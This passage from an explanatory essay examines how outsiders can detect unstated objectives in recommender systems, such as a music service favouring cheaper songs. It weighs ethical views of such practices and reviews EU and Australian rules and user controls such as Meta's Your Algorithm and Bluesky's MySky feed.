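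But suppose the cheaper song was also the more popular one in 80 of the pairs, and ranked higher in all of them. Both explanations predict this, so those pairs don't favour either one. In the other 20 pairs, the more expensive song was more popular, and it ranked higher in 16, which supports the service's explanation.

If the cheaper song had ranked higher in 10 of those 20 pairs, the service might well be weighing cost against popularity. The auditor could then estimate how much more popular a more expensive song has to be to rank above a cheaper one, which would roughly measure how much weight the service gives to cost. In practice, the hard part would be finding out the royalties.

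Researchers can also start from a known objective by building the recommender system themselves. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to run one for real users on open social networks such as Bluesky. If a feed built only to predict likes and replies had the same slant as X's, there would be less reason to suspect X of a political aim, though the experiment couldn't reveal what X is trying to achieve. The comparison would also be imperfect because Bluesky has different users.

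### Access to platforms' data under Article 40

Platforms' own records contain much of the evidence that outsiders lack. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to give researchers access to data for studying "systemic risks". The European Commission has designated about 25 of these services. It added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

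Researchers can ask a platform for public data, such as posts that anyone can read. For non-public data, they must apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there. As of mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk on the subject by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

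Applicants for non-public data must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interests in the matter, meet security standards and submit a separate application for each platform. They must also specify which data they want without having seen it. Platforms have to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns reports that these are still "highly superficial". Public data should be simpler to get, but platforms disagree about what counts as public and don't always respond to requests.

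The focus on systemic risks also limits what researchers can study. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. A researcher who suspected that a service favoured cheaper songs would have to present this as a systemic risk.

Researchers have asked for the records of platforms' own A/B tests. These could be especially useful for identifying objectives, since they would show which results led a company to adopt a change. Suppose 10 of the changes a platform tested raised viewing time but lowered users' satisfaction in surveys. If the platform launched nine of them, it valued viewing time more than satisfaction, even if it had said otherwise in public.

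The Digital Services Act also requires designated platforms to offer a recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which gives researchers an alternative to compare with the default, as X's two feeds did in 2023. Platforms must also explain their algorithms to regulators and publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir have helped build a searchable library of them.

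X has been the main test of enforcement. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations, its first decision that a platform had broken the act. Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government has announced it will join the challenge.

The Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the rules on 15 July 2026. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out, which gives it until about mid-January 2027. According to TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026), the plan covers advertising transparency and wider access for researchers to public data. Even if X carries out the whole plan, researchers will still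 need the slower route to see what its model predicted for each post or which test results its engineers acted on.

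## When an unstated objective wrongs the user

Proof that a music service favours cheaper songs would not settle whether it has wronged its listeners. That depends on what a recommender system owes the people who use it, and three cases bring out the disagreements:

- A music service plays a song more often because its label accepted a lower royalty.
- A film service doesn't have the film a member searches for and offers similar ones instead.
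- A video platform reserves some of its recommendations for new creators, so viewers get slightly weaker suggestions today.

Suppose that in each case nobody tells the user the reason.

### What a recommender system owes its users

On one view, a recommender system is like a shop display. Shopkeepers put profitable goods at eye level, manufacturers pay supermarkets for shelf space, and customers expect both. By this comparison, a service wrongs its users only if it lies to them or sells them something defective.

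The comparison with a shop window is weakest where users can't see what shoppers can. Everyone who passes a window sees the same display and prices, whereas each listener gets a private selection with no sign of what any song costs the service. Some platforms have also denied having commercial aims. Fortune (2015) reported that Facebook insisted every change to its News Feed followed what users wanted and not its own business incentives. Users who believed this had no reason to expect the feed to serve Facebook's commercial interests.

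In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin compares online companies to doctors and lawyers. He argues that companies that collect a lot of data about people and encourage their trust should owe them duties of care and loyalty. He accepts that these duties would be narrower than a doctor's, because users expect the companies to make money, but he maintains that a company must not win people's trust and then use what it knows against them. Applied to recommendations, this suggests that an adviser with a stake in the choice should disclose that stake or set it aside.

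In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. This is a serious problem for a full duty of loyalty to users. It matters less for a duty to disclose, which a company can meet while pursuing profit.

*Online Manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), focuses more on how a platform influences people. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making by exploiting a weakness in their emotions or habits of thought. Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, but people don't notice manipulation while it is happening. Manipulation is wrong because it takes away people's control over their own decisions, so good intentions don't excuse it. An unnoticed influence isn't enough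 to show manipulation, since people fail to notice most design choices and some film has to come first in a row. A critic therefore also has to identify the weakness that a design exploits.

In *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (2020), Silvia Milano, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue that research has focused too narrowly on users and neglected suppliers and society. On this view, a ranking can wrong a musician even when every listener is content, and a recommender can be justified in showing users something other than their best match.

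Public broadcasters already have duties of this kind. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), based on interviews at the BBC and six other European broadcasters, found that these broadcasters cared more about reaching a wide range of people than about maximizing engagement. It also found that they did little to tell audiences where and how they used recommender systems, so even a public-spirited objective can go unstated. But the stakeholder view has no rule for weighing users' losses against other people's gains, so an operator could use it to defend almost any objective.

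### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Song promoted for a lower royalty | Substitute for a missing film | Exposure for new creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop window | Acceptable | Acceptable, though a good shopkeeper would mention that the film is missing | Acceptable |
| Adviser | Wrong unless disclosed | Wrong unless the service says the film is missing | Acceptable if the viewer gains in the long run |
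| Manipulation | Wrong if it exploits inattention | Usually acceptable | Usually acceptable |
| Stakeholders | Depends on what other musicians lose | Usually acceptable | Usually right, if no viewer bears too much of the cost |

The shop-window and adviser views of the song differ largely on a factual question, whether listeners expect payments to influence a personalized session. Researchers could ask a sample of listeners how they think the service chooses songs, then tell them about the royalty and ask whether they feel misled. If most had already assumed that payments played a part, the case for calling the practice a betrayal would be much weaker.

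Whether recommending the song is manipulative depends on the setting. A service that slips it into a sleep playlist relies on the listener not paying attention. If the same song appears in a list of new releases, the listener can decide whether to play it.

Telling listeners which songs are promoted solves only part of the problem for musicians. A singer who refuses a lower royalty can still lose plays to one who accepts it.

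Netflix conceals less when a member searches for a film it doesn't have, because members know what they typed and can see that the film isn't in the results. A loyal adviser would still tell the member that the film is unavailable, since the member might otherwise keep searching or suspect a spelling mistake. Netflix would be manipulating members if it had designed the results to stop them noticing that the film was missing, but the evidence that it did this is weak.

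The adviser and stakeholder views differ on reserved exposure. With the 2% reserve in the earlier example, someone who sees 400 videos a day would finish 1.6 fewer. An adviser loyal to this viewer has to ask whether better videos later will make up for that loss. They won't if the viewer is about to leave the platform. The stakeholder view also counts the gains to the creators and to everyone who later enjoys their work.

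### Does "for you" make a claim?

"For you" can mean that the service used your data to choose an item, or that it chose the item in your interests. A promoted song can be "for you" in the first sense without being the song you would enjoy most. But in ordinary speech, someone who says "I picked this for you" implies that they were thinking of your enjoyment, not of a commission.

Listeners can't hear the songs that the service left out, so they can't check the phrase the way customers can check a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town, by trying the café next door. This makes the phrase harder to excuse as harmless exaggeration, as a defender of the shop-window view could try to do.

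The size of the departure matters too. Suppose a listener has an 80% chance of enjoying one song and a 79% chance of enjoying a promoted one. Few people would feel misled if the service played the promoted song, but many would if the chance of enjoying it were only 55%. The label therefore seems to imply only that the service gave priority to what the user would probably enjoy. That remains true if the service uses commercial terms to settle near-ties, but not if those terms regularly put much weaker matches first.

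Acting in someone's interests can also mean overriding their wishes. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that infers a user has an eating disorder may, or even must, withhold dieting videos the user wants to see. The adviser view gives no clear answer, because loyalty to a person's health conflicts with loyalty to their expressed choice.

### Do constraints need disclosure too?

A service doesn't need to tell members about most operational constraints. Knowing that a row has room for only ten titles, or that the page must load quickly, would not change what they do. A missing licence is different because a member who knows about it can rent the film elsewhere. A useful test is whether a reasonable user would act differently with the information, which sometimes means disclosing a constraint but not an objective.

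Disclosure rules that exempted all constraints would also be easy to avoid. A film service that subtracts licence fees from its scores could instead cap total fees, show members the same rows of films, and truthfully say that its only objective was their enjoyment. It makes more sense to base disclosure rules on how a formula affects what people see than on how engineers write it.

### Objections to disclosure

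Search-engine spam shows that suppliers may game a ranking if a platform publishes its exact rules. That risk is a reason to keep the rules secret, but a much weaker reason to hide from users that a label paid a commission, since the label already knows. A platform can also say that cost affects its rankings without publishing a formula that suppliers could exploit.

A company can protect its trade secrets and still tell users what its rankings favor. Competitors could copy a detailed model, but they would learn little from a sentence such as "we sometimes prefer songs that cost us less". The company may find that sentence embarrassing, but that doesn't justify keeping it secret. When the details matter, an auditor can inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

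A service can disclose its objectives even if its weights change often, because the objectives change less often. X's published weights changed several times within a few months in 2026, and Pinterest's software picks new ones for each request. A service could also report results instead of weights. It could rerun a listener's sessions with the commercial terms removed from the formula and report, for example, that those terms had changed 50 of the 1,000 tracks played that month. That figure would remain meaningful however often engineers adjusted the formula.

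Explanations can expose sensitive information. A message telling someone that the platform has hidden dieting videos because of a suspected eating disorder would reveal a guess about their health, perhaps to anyone looking over their shoulder. Explaining the general rule on a help page would be kinder. *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* (Angus, Burgess and Third, 2026) describes a policy that YouTube could explain this way. It limits how often teenagers see videos that break no rules but might harm them if watched in large numbers, such as make-up videos.

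The objection with the best evidence behind it is that people don't read notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment. A sentence about commercial considerations deep in a service's terms is therefore unlikely to inform many people. Notices might work better at the point of choice, but experiments have found that they can have surprising effects.

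### How disclosure changes choices

In *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, Sahni and Nair (2020) ran an experiment with about 200,000 users of a restaurant-search service in 13 Asian cities. They randomly varied whether the service told users that a restaurant's listing was a paid advertisement. Disclosure increased calls to the restaurant by 77%. The effect was larger for users searching away from their usual city and for restaurants with few ratings, which suggests that users took the advertisement as a sign of quality.

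This is clear evidence that a short label can change behaviour, though not in the direction critics of paid placement might expect. It also weakens the fear that disclosing paid placement must cost a platform money. A "promoted" label on a song might have the same effect, or it might put people off, because a restaurant that buys an advertisement risks its own money, while a record company that accepts a lower royalty pays only if people listen.

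Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to add £8 to the true value instead of £4, but the listener's discount grows only from £1 to £3, the listener's error rises from £3 to £5.

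The managers who set a recommender's weights might feel free to favour the platform's interests more once it has published a notice, just as people in the jar experiment may have felt that a warning gave them licence to exaggerate. Neither experiment tested a personalized feed, where users make hundreds of small choices and may soon stop noticing any label.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

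Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters. They must explain why they suggest certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between several rankings, the control must be easy to reach from the place where the ranked items appear.

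A platform could list parameters such as viewing history, popularity and location without explaining that its objective in combining them is to keep people subscribed. A 2021 draft would have required platforms to disclose "the objective of the optimisation" and the relative weight of each parameter, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021). The final article mentions neither, although a regulator could argue that explaining why an item appears requires stating the objective.

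Small influences can also go undisclosed. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms don't have to disclose every parameter, and that the duty to list parameters in the terms doesn't cover search engines. If a song's cost only affects the order of songs that would otherwise rank almost equally, a service might reasonably not disclose it.

The article is also limited to online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information supplied by their users and spread it to the public at their request. These include YouTube, social networks and marketplaces. The article probably doesn't apply to Netflix, because Netflix licenses its catalogue, and it may also not apply to music that Spotify licenses from labels.

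Budzinski and Karg (2022) concluded in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* that the transparency duties would not prevent distorted competition or ideological bias and might prove a "paper tiger". They are right that describing a bias does not remove it. But regulators and researchers can check a published description, and a platform that publishes a false one has broken the law whatever its objective.

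Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, according to Prighter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their interests. A list of the week's most popular videos would qualify, and so would a list of products ordered by profit margin, because neither uses personal data. The option therefore protects people from profiling but not from unstated objectives in general.

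The EDPB (2025), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. It also advises them not to keep collecting personal data to profile users who choose the option without profiling. Otherwise those users would get a less personalised feed without more privacy.

The act also treats some objectives as a matter of public risk. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the largest platforms must consider the design of their recommender systems when they assess and reduce systemic risks. This is closer to the stakeholder view, since a recommender system can put public health or elections at risk even if individual users are satisfied.

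### Ranking, paid placement and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation deals more directly with payment. Article 5 requires marketplaces and search engines to explain their main ranking parameters. If sellers can pay for a better position, the explanation must describe how payment affects the ranking. Companies don't have to reveal their algorithms or details that would help someone manipulate results in ways that harm consumers, which answers much of the objection about gaming. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that these rules protect business users, while Article 27 mainly protects consumers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

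Since 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The amending directive says payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission. Discovery Mode closely fits that example, because record labels pay Spotify a commission on songs they want it to prioritize. But the ban covers results for a consumer's search query, and a listener who starts a personalized session hasn't searched for anything.

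This rule gives less protection to people who let the service choose for them, which is odd because they depend on the service more than people who search. People who search have at least said what they want and can compare the results with it.

The directive's general ban on misleading omissions could still help. A trader must not leave out information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision, including whether to keep a product. A subscriber could therefore argue that undisclosed promotion, or the removal of a film without notice, affected their decision to keep paying. They would have to show that the missing information was important enough to change that decision, which is easier to imagine for a large bias than for an occasional promoted song.

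The Digital Markets Act restricts some objectives instead of requiring disclosure. Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing and requires fair and transparent ranking conditions. Article 13 bars gatekeepers from evading their obligations, including through interface design. Franck and Peitz conclude that the act protects certain choices and access rights but does not regulate control over recommendations as such. A gatekeeper that favoured whichever independent seller paid the highest commission would not be favouring its own product. The act does not include film and music subscription services among the types of service for which the Commission can designate gatekeepers.

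None of these laws fully resolves the three cases. Lawmakers give the promoted song the most attention, but neither the rules for platforms nor the rules for search fully cover it. Article 27 requires disclosure of reserved exposure only if it is one of the main parameters, and at 2% of recommendations it may not be.

### Meta's controls

Some critics would rather give users control than more information. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced Your Algorithm for Facebook. The feature lets people add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). According to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but it combines users' requests with its existing signals.

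The word "combines" leaves Meta free to decide how much a stated preference counts. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that the company's announcement contains no public formula for weighing stated preferences. Suppose a request to see fewer disaster videos lowers their score by 0.3, and each one the user watches to the end raises it by 0.1. Finishing three of them would cancel the request. The user might have finished them out of worry or to check whether they were true, and Meta couldn't tell these reasons from enjoyment by viewing time alone.

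Trattner, who researches news recommenders, proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for a stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" could keep adapting to behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that user feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary and don't cover adults. On Meta's Threads, a user's request to the algorithm lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That limit suits someone following a match better than someone who wants to avoid a subject permanently.

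All these controls let people tell Meta which topics they like, but not how much weight to give to keeping them on the service. When Instagram introduced an earlier version, Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* observed that users couldn't ask for fewer ads. Better information about interests helps people and also helps a company predict engagement.

User satisfaction is a poor test of whether such tools work. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could still make people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice large effects of controls that worked. A better test would be to ask one of two randomly chosen groups to remove a topic, then count how often the topic appeared in each group's feed over the next few months.

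### Australia's choice of default feed

In September 2026 the Australian government proposed requiring social media platforms to ask new and existing users which feed they want to see first. Under the plan, announced in the Prime Minister's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), people over 16 could keep personalized recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the requirement into law on 25 November as part of a wider duty to prevent online harm. The maximum penalty for breaching that duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

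A user's choice of feed has to last beyond a single session. X and other platforms already have a feed of followed accounts, but a service can switch people back to recommendations each time they open the app. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the new law is due to take effect after a 12-month transition and that the minister will make detailed rules on which services it covers and how the controls work.

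*Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless people asked for them. Defaults matter because many people never change them. Most participants in the 2023 experiment on X started on the default algorithmic feed, though some probably preferred it. The effect of the Australian notice may depend on details such as what happens when somebody dismisses it.

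A platform would still control a good deal after a user opted out. GeekRadar notes that the government's description doesn't specify how posts from followed accounts are ordered or what data the app may collect. Angus and colleagues point out that even a chronological feed needs rules about what to include, where to place advertisements and how to detect spam. They argue that choosing between two modes that the platform designed gives people only limited power.

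Opting out stops new recommendations, but the X experiment suggested that the effects of earlier ones can persist because those recommendations influenced whom people follow.

ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported that the opposition has promised to repeal the law and that the American ambassador warned its penalties would push platforms to remove lawful speech. Those objections are mainly to the wider duty of care. Giving users a choice of feed doesn't require platforms to remove anything.

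### MySky

MySky, a feed that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built for the open social network Bluesky, lets people control the weights directly. It has more than 60,000 daily users. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a panel with settings for each stage of the system. In one example, 30% of candidate posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from popular posts, and raising one share lowers the others.

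Other sliders set how much weight the ranking gives to engagement and to constructiveness, so the user can see the trade-off between them and decide. Suppose the system multiplies each score by its slider setting and adds the results. An angry post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.7. With both sliders at 0.5, the thoughtful post ranks higher, with 0.60 to the angry post's 0.55. With engagement at 0.8 and constructiveness at 0.2, the angry post ranks higher, with 0.76 to 0.54.

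Of the three tools, MySky is the most complete answer to unstated objectives, but only for people willing to use it. Its makers still decide what counts as constructive, and a user who disagrees can turn that slider down but can't change the definition. Bluesky controls which posts are available. DiResta and Kramer stress the "tremendous power in default settings", and that applies to MySky too, since anyone who never opens the panel gets the balance its makers chose.
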